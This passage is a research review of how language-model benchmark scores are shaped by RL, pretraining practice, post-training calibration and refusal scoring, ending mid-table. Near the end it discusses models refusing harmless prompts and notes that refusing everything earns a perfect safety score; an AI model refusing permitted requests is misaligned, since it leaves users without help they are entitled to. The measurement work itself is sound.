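In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) divided the gains of 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from answering within the token limit, and "reliability" is the gain from answering correctly more often once finished. "Reach" is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the same quantity for the trained model. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Even eight wrong answers are weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as reach after Yang resampled them or read the solutions.

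When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reliability also rose on physics for all 16 models in this group, although they had trained mainly on mathematics, so the training did more than make them repeat familiar solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations and likewise concludes that this training changes their outputs but not how they represent arithmetic errors.

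For small open models, reinforcement learning with the usual recipes mostly makes correct answers more frequent. The models learn to solve some new problems but often lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. Choosing the training problems differently avoids most of these losses.

### Understated baselines and spurious rewards

Some of the gain on single tries doesn't require the model to get better at solving problems. What Yang calls "finishing" accounted for 82% of the change when the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and the starting model often ran out. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens, so the tight limit had understated what they could do.

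The form of the answer can have the same effect. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no solved examples and noticed that the responses were often badly formatted or nonsensical, so part of the rise from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH-500 probably came from learning the expected answer format. Olmo-3-7B achieved most of a similar gain without training when its responses began with "Okay". Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any boxed expression was correct, and this looser rule raised the base model's score on every benchmark. They think the quick gains from short training partly reflect better instruction following.

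A base model's poor formatting exaggerates the trained model's lead at k = 1 but has much less effect on which model leads at k = 256. A base model that puts its answer in the right form one time in five loses 80% of its score on single tries. If it usually solves the problem, however, 256 tries will still include many correct answers in the right form.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right. Wu and colleagues and Yang both discuss this result. Such rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do, such as a way of writing solutions that training made more common. The model may have learned this from similar tasks during pretraining. Researchers who report a gain from a new reward should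 therefore also report the gain from a random one.

### What small models can't settle

These experiments do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to the frontier systems of 2026. Training is expensive, and Wen and colleagues note that most studies have used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters. A larger model may solve many more of its training problems at least occasionally, which would give reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. Companies can also train for longer and on more varied tasks.

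Frontier systems have also gone well beyond competition problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the systems also benefit from larger pretraining and may use tools or search.

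### Being right every time

For many uses, making correct answers more frequent matters more than adding ability. In the invented case, training raised the chance of four correct answers in a row from almost zero to 33%. Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of reliability in 18 recent models, using questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam.

The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants that need the same skill, and each model answered every prompt six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on all of four tries, 16 correct answers in total:

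```
family score = product over the four prompts of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
```

If a model gives one wrong answer among its 24 responses to a family, its accuracy there is 96%, but the family score is only 5/15, or 33%. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | One try | All of 16 tries | At least one of 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 100.0 |
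| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 98.8 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. The strict score depends on how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, whatever the prompt, it would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The top models do better because their errors are concentrated on a few prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, which retrying wouldn't fix, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

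Most failures don't look like a missing skill. A model that couldn't count objects should fail several prompts in the same family, but when one of the top 12 models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed only one. A model used to label the wrong answers classified 73% of them as errors of visual perception. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

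Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the scores don't give a general error rate on easy questions. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because each human tester saw a question only once. The testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. A person with that accuracy on each of four prompts would get all four right 68% of the time if their errors were independent.

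### Different wordings of one request

People who ask the same thing rarely use the same words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, define the accessibility of a question as the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the spread of these shares across a benchmark. If A is a question's accessibility, then

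```
Access@k   = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ   (at least one of k wordings succeeds)
Reliable@k = average of Aᵏ             (all k wordings succeed)
```

Suppose one model correctly answers half the wordings of every question, and another correctly answers every wording of half the questions and none of the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. With two wordings of each question drawn independently at random, the first model has an expected Access@2 of 75% and Reliable@2 of 25%, while the second has 50% for both.

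Faghih and colleagues tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks, with several machine-written paraphrases of each question. Access@5 requires a model to succeed on at least one of five wordings, while Reliable@5 requires it to succeed on all five. Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points, the two metrics ranked the models in opposite orders for 53%. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

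Rewording a question changed whether the model answered correctly more often than resampling did. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two Qwen3-8B answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to two different wordings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, using five wordings for five tries instead of repeating one wording significantly raised the chance that at least one try succeeded and lowered the chance that all five did. The pass@k studies of reinforcement learning sampled a fixed wording of each problem, so they may have underestimated what both base and trained models could solve.

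Reasoning can also change a model's reliability more than its average accuracy. When Faghih and colleagues switched on thinking in six Qwen3 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, that share rose by more than accuracy did for all six. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, which may not match how people phrase requests. Reliability can be measured with no more responses than an ordinary test by asking half the questions in two wordings each. On most of the benchmarks, this method estimated average performance about as precisely as the ordinary test.

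## How much of a score comes from practice on the type of task tested?

A model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has practised for a mathematics benchmark, even if it has never seen the benchmark's questions. Models can also get this practice during pretraining, so it affects the scores of base models too. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this practice "training on the test task" and argues that it explains most of the lead that base models from late 2023 and 2024 had over earlier ones.

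### Practice and leaked questions

A leak occurs when a benchmark's own questions get into the training data. If a web page contains MMLU's question about glucose and its answer, a model can answer that question correctly by remembering the page. Practice is training on the same type of task, such as a thousand multiple-choice questions on other subjects with lettered options. These don't reveal MMLU's answers, but they teach the model to match an option to its letter, which can raise its score across the whole test.

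Developers often choose to train models on the type of task tested, whereas test questions usually leak into training data by accident, and researchers agree they don't belong there. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the task type acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because predicting the next token differs from answering questions and developers want to narrow that gap.

Searching training data for copies of test items can find leaks, but it can't show whether a model has practised the type of task tested. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), on training agents that work through a computer's command line, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It checks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Even if it found none, the agents would still have practised the kind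 of work that a command-line benchmark tests.

### How base models came to practise

Some developers have included this kind of practice in pretraining. The reports on Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo describe adding instruction data, which developers previously used only in post-training. StableLM 2's developer rewrote some of the model's pretraining data to look more like question answering. To give an invented example, "Paris is the capital of France" might become "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer: Paris".

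The choice of ordinary documents can have a similar effect. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared mixtures of text by how well the resulting models did on benchmarks. This process can favour text that helps with exams even if no one adds exam questions.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests what happens when a developer does this openly. The method scores web documents by their similarity to examples from a benchmark's training set, then keeps the best-scoring tenth of the text. Models trained on this text needed only 35% to 55% of the computation to match models trained on text from existing filters. These are average scores for models with 7 billion parameters, in percent:

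| Documents chosen for their similarity to | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Neither (an existing quality filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Choosing documents to target the standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. Leaked questions can't explain the gain. In shorter runs, removing text that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points, and using the test questions to choose documents gave almost the same result as using the training examples.

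So even a base model may have had a lot of practice on the type of task tested. This makes it harder to compare base and instruction-tuned models, because some of the base model's apparent raw ability may come from instruction data in its pretraining.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

To measure the effect of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023 because reports on models from late 2023 onwards begin to mention such training. They then compared older and newer models that used the same amount of computation in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this measure, Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion, took about 7.2 × 10²³.

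They fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

```
A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θ · N + r + ε
```

A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU. C is the computation used in pretraining, and c_e is the value of log C at which models begin to do better than chance. Below c_e, the max function returns zero, so extra computation doesn't change accuracy. Above it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

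This example uses invented values of α = 0.15 and c_e = 22, and base-10 logarithms. An older model trained with 10²⁴ operations would score 0.25 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on MMLU. If θ is 0.07, a newer model trained with the same number of operations would score 0.62.

Newer models had a fitted lead over older ones of 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this training, the difference was about half a point on both benchmarks, with newer models slightly behind on MMLU, and was no longer statistically significant.

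The fine-tuning improved older models much more than newer ones, often lifting them from chance by ten points or more, as one would expect if the newer models had already done most of this practice. The fine-tuning also changed the models' ranking on MMLU, moving them 4.8 places on average and as many as 16. Beforehand, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

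### Can practice recreate the gap?

Fine-tuning evened out the scores, but this doesn't prove that practice caused the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to produce such a gap themselves. They took only older models and trained one copy of each on the practice data for a single pass. These copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups received the same fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

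They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only each model's training compute and accuracy. On GSM8K, it was right 73.9% of the time, but only 52.5% of the time after the older models had practised, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The other check changed the test instead of the models. Hugging Face's ranking used cloze scoring for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran both benchmarks that way and then again as lettered questions in the style of MMLU. They also ran MMLU with cloze scoring. The table gives the size of the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in points:

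| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Lettered questions | Lettered questions, after shared fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the differences of 7 points or more are statistically significant.

Skill with lettered questions explains all three rows. If newer models had instead memorised the benchmark answers, they should have done better with cloze scoring too, because a model that remembers the right answer should give its text a high probability. Models can often retrieve a fact in one format and not in another, so they might remember leaked questions only in lettered form, but that is a poor explanation for HellaSwag, which doesn't normally have letters.

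GSM8K can't be checked in the same way, because it has no answer options to hide. Older models could catch up by training on other mathematics problems, so leaks aren't needed to explain a 19-point gap. Some newer models could still have seen GSM8K questions, and Hugging Face has named GSM8K as one of the benchmarks that ended up in instruction data.

Results on two newer benchmarks make leaks look even less important. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, was new when the models were trained. Newer models still led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR, but those gaps shrank to 0.2 and zero after the shared fine-tuning. New or secret questions therefore protect against leaks, but models can still score higher because they have practiced the type of task.

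### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Practice also affects how abilities seem to grow with scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Older models' MMLU scores followed this pattern, staying near 25% until about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, and then improving quickly.

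That starting point is the threshold c_e in the equation, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tracked as the older models practised. After 64,000 multiple-choice questions, it fell from 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰, near the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to log C explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% afterwards. On GSM8K, the threshold fell to about a seventeenth of its original value after 320,000 problems. Much of the suddenness therefore came from a skill that only the larger models had learned in pretraining.

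Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, have a different explanation, which blames the researcher's choice of metric. Consider an answer of ten tokens that earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
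|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 97% | 73.7% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but in the second it seems not to improve at all and then to improve suddenly. Quanta Magazine reports that larger models got gradually more of the digits right on addition problems, so their ability to add was growing well before they got whole sums right.

This explanation works less well for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Accuracy on one question still jumps from 0 to 1, so Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a continuous measure such as the Brier score, where lower is better. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. A model that gives four options 25% each gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and one that gives the right option 40% and the others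 20% each gets 0.48. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp improvement on MMLU with this score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same for the Brier score and for the probability of the correct answer.

This is probably because no metric can recover a model's knowledge from the probabilities of the answer letters if the model hasn't learned to use those letters. Cloze scoring avoids that problem, and MMLU scores rose more smoothly with it even though the metric was still accuracy.

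The metric and the answer format can't explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares how models that differ only in their random starting point perform on additions longer than those in their training data. Their results fall into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters as they learn to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next.

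Baherwani and colleagues traced these jumps to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each part of the network uses. When they copied the patterns from just after a jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average, and some of the smallest never did. Such jumps are real changes in what a model can do, but the study used small models on narrow tasks. MMLU averages thousands of questions, so sudden gains on individual skills needn't produce a sudden gain in the overall score.

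### Tuning every model before the test

If practice can't be prevented, an evaluator can give every model the same amount. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and, for each of 24 benchmarks, fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on the benchmark's training set before testing it, which produced 1,464 tuned models.

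Different benchmarks ranked the models more alike after the fine-tuning. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before the fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

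After the fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues describe this method as measuring a model's potential. They see it as a guide for people who plan to adapt a model to their own task, and recommend ordinary testing for those who will use a model as it is.

Higher agreement alone doesn't make the new rankings more valid, because a list of the models by size, starting at 70 million parameters, would also look much the same on every benchmark. Stronger evidence is that ranking the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, before any fine-tuning, agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The average τ was 0.78, so the new order isn't just a product of the fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only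 0.51.

One weakness of the method is that the score depends on which practice data the evaluator picks, as Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

Their alternative needs no training set. The model first goes through reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and earns a reward when a response matches the majority of its own responses. Using a different question in the first step changed the score by less than a point. Models did about equally well on a half of the test that they hadn't practised on, which suggests that the scores don't depend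 on having seen the specific questions.

Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other groups had built from it. In published results, those models scored 27 points higher than the base model on average, though some of that gap may have come from differences in test settings between papers. After every model had the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept a clear lead. That fits the pass@k evidence, where this kind of training extended the range of problems a model could solve and ordinary reinforcement learning mostly didn't.

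### Does equal practice remove a real difference?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they knew more. A critic could reply that practice also builds ability, since someone who works through 600,000 mathematics problems learns more than how to format an answer. If the newer models had learned arithmetic from similar problems in pretraining, they really were better at it, and the shared fine-tuning removed the difference by teaching arithmetic to the older models too.

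For MMLU, this objection is weak. Wang and Heckel note that its practice data consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, which are unlikely to teach a model law or anatomy. Cloze scoring, which requires no fine-tuning, also showed almost no difference in knowledge. The objection is much stronger for GSM8K, because both the benchmark and the practice data consist of mathematics problems. The experiment shows that older models could reach the same level with modest further training, but not that the newer models' 19-point lead was only a matter of format. Someone using a base model for arithmetic without further training would have been right to choose a newer one.

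Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks can help distinguish general ability from the effects of practice, because general ability should carry over. When developers chose web text for its similarity to ten standard benchmarks, the gain did not carry over to 39 others. When they chose text similar to the 39 instead, scores on the standard ten were comparable to those obtained with an ordinary filter. This suggests that practice on a wide range of tasks harms other abilities less than practice on a narrow range.

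Fine-tuning doesn't erase every difference between models. Those with more pretraining computation still scored higher, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, and both leads remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice data suited these tests less well, since most of its questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The remaining lead on MATH could be a real improvement or the result of another mismatch in the practice data.

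The causal claim also rests on two assumptions. No one can observe how much a model practised in pretraining, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to assume that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing practice into its pretraining. They also assumed that enough fine-tuning brings every model to the point where more practice no longer helps. They estimate that, apart from practice, being newer changes a model's score by −0.4 points on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is therefore compatible with a real advantage of about six points for either newer or older models.

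Dividing the models by training language gave a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but both leads shrank to about one point after fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the November 2023 cutoff produced the original finding by chance, though the two divisions overlap.

The method is hardest to apply to the most widely used models, because some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune them. Many benchmarks also no longer come with training data, and fine-tuning takes a lot of computing. In the 56-model study, it took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, compared with about 400 for the testing. If evaluators can't fine-tune a model, they can still ask the same questions in a form that it is less likely to have practised. A large drop in the score would suggest that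 the original score depended on the format, but a small drop could mean either that it didn't or that the model had practised both forms.

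## What do benchmarks of confidence, truthfulness and refusal measure after post-training?

Practice can raise a model's score on a knowledge test, but it doesn't change which answers are correct. Tests of confidence, truthfulness and refusal depend more on post-training because they score how a model responds, which post-training changes. For example, when asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a base model predicts how a text containing the question would continue, so it gives "yes" a high probability if many such texts repeat the myth. A post-trained model follows a policy, a way of responding that its training reinforced, so it may correct the myth, add a warning or decline to give medical advice.

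### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

```
ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|
```

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in two bins:

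| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 80% or above | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. This model got 67 of 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 67%, its ECE would be zero, but its right and wrong answers would all have the same confidence.

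The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on MMLU questions and that its calibration was clearly worse after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the training from that of the chat template. It tested six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU, reading confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. In the chat condition, it started each reply with "Answer:", which made the next token more likely to be an answer letter.

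| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
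| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. On average, the change of weights added 0.13 to the ECE and the template another 0.03. With its template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, which is about what a model would get if it gave every answer it chose a confidence of 100%. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe computing ECE over all four options, but that would roughly halve the figure for such a model, so the table probably covers only the chosen answers.)

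### Which kinds of training do the damage?

The tuned models in the table had all gone through several kinds of training, so it can't show which kind was responsible. The training objective gives a clue. Suppose that, on a set of questions with two options, a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct text, which here is

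```
at 0.7:  −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696
at 0.6:  −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673
```

The loss is lowest when the probability equals the accuracy, so this kind of training corrects overconfidence. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer encourages overconfidence instead. If there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time, giving that answer with probability q earns an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. The reward is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model to put all its probability on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

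In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop the argument about pretraining and test it on written answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

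They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict given responses, were both better calibrated than the third, which had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

Other experiments also link preference optimization and reinforcement learning to poor calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, and only supervised fine-tuning produced good calibration. The design may have exaggerated the difference, because the rejected responses for GSM8K and a trivia test were empty strings. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement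 learning with GRPO raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Supervised fine-tuning can also increase confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The share of confident errors grew at every stage, reaching 3.83%, 13.7 times the base model's share.

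The prompt can also make a base model poorly calibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason before answering GSM8K problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 responses, so the models were underconfident. They suggest that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict its own answers before it starts to write, which it can't do on a problem that needs reasoning. A calibration score therefore depends on the evaluation setup as well as the model.

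### Asking the model how sure it is

If post-training distorts the probabilities, an evaluator could ask the model for its confidence instead. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of asking on MMLU: the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". For all six models and all three methods, the tuned model in its chat template had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. With percentages, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B was 0.17 for the base model and 0.41 for the tuned model.

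These figures don't contradict the 2023 result, because the task was different. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and many were answers the model would never have chosen. A model that tends to state high confidence in any answer it is shown does very badly on such a test. The experiment still shows that stated confidence doesn't undo the harm from post-training.

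Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The average gap was 16 to 27 points, depending on the method, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points. The gap also appeared on GSM8K and on MMLU questions without options, so it isn't limited to multiple choice. Moving the answer into the user's turn lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 without any retraining. Two evaluators could therefore report quite different calibration for the same model if they put the answer in different turns.

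### Less varied responses

The same pressure towards certainty makes a model's sampled responses more alike. If a base model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, two samples will agree 30% of the time. If post-training changes these to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, they will agree 94% of the time. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that the probabilities of the first token became more concentrated at every stage of training.

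Agreement between the samples is then no longer good evidence that the answer is right. Raising the temperature to 2 would lower the 0.97 to about 0.77, but also make every other token in the response more random. A test that needs a range of responses, such as different story ideas or the spread of opinion in a population, may therefore reflect post-training more than what the model learned from pretraining.

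### From imitating falsehoods to avoiding them

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how far models imitate human falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, which makes sense for models trained to predict what people write. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their own theory to fail on TruthfulQA because its questions are an unusual selection in which the popular answer is often wrong. A base model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can therefore be confidently wrong on these.

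The benchmark has two main versions. In the multiple-choice version, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers. In the generated version, the model writes an answer, and a person or a trained grader judges separately whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

Counting refusals as truthful lets a model raise its score by being more cautious. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions, 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly. If post-training teaches it to decline 25 of the questions it would have got wrong, its truthfulness score rises from 50% to 75%, although it gives no more correct information. The share of answers that are both true and informative stays at 50%, so an evaluator needs that figure to tell whether the model knows more or is only more cautious.

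OpenAI reported that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality, including multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but worsened its calibration on MMLU. Declining to answer can't explain the multiple-choice gain, because the evaluator reads the model's ranking of fixed answers. GPT-4's pretraining data probably contained both the myths in TruthfulQA and their corrections, and post-training then made the model favour the corrections. This is a real improvement for users, but it isn't the same as learning new facts or knowing when an answer is wrong.

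A high TruthfulQA score is also hard to interpret because Chandak and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues found that scores depend partly on how the questions and options are worded. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used TruthfulQA questions, models were again 8 to 11 points more confident in answers from their own turn than in the same answers from a user. For a current assistant, TruthfulQA mostly measures whether training has taught it to avoid well-known misconceptions when they appear in roughly the same form as in the benchmark.

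### One refusal, two scores

If a model replies "I can't help with that" to an exam question about how a toxin blocks nerve signals, the reply scores zero on a knowledge test, as happened with Llama2-7B-Chat's refusals on MMLU. The same reply gets full marks on a safety test if the request is for help making the toxin.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score, even when the guess has only a 20% chance of being right. Suppose one model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, while another answers 72 correctly and 8 incorrectly and declines 20. The first model has higher accuracy, but the second is right on 90% of the questions it attempts. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately lets readers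 decide which model they prefer.

Safety tests have the opposite weakness, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) therefore measures refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately. These are some of its results after DPO, in percent:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Difference |
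|---|---|---|---|
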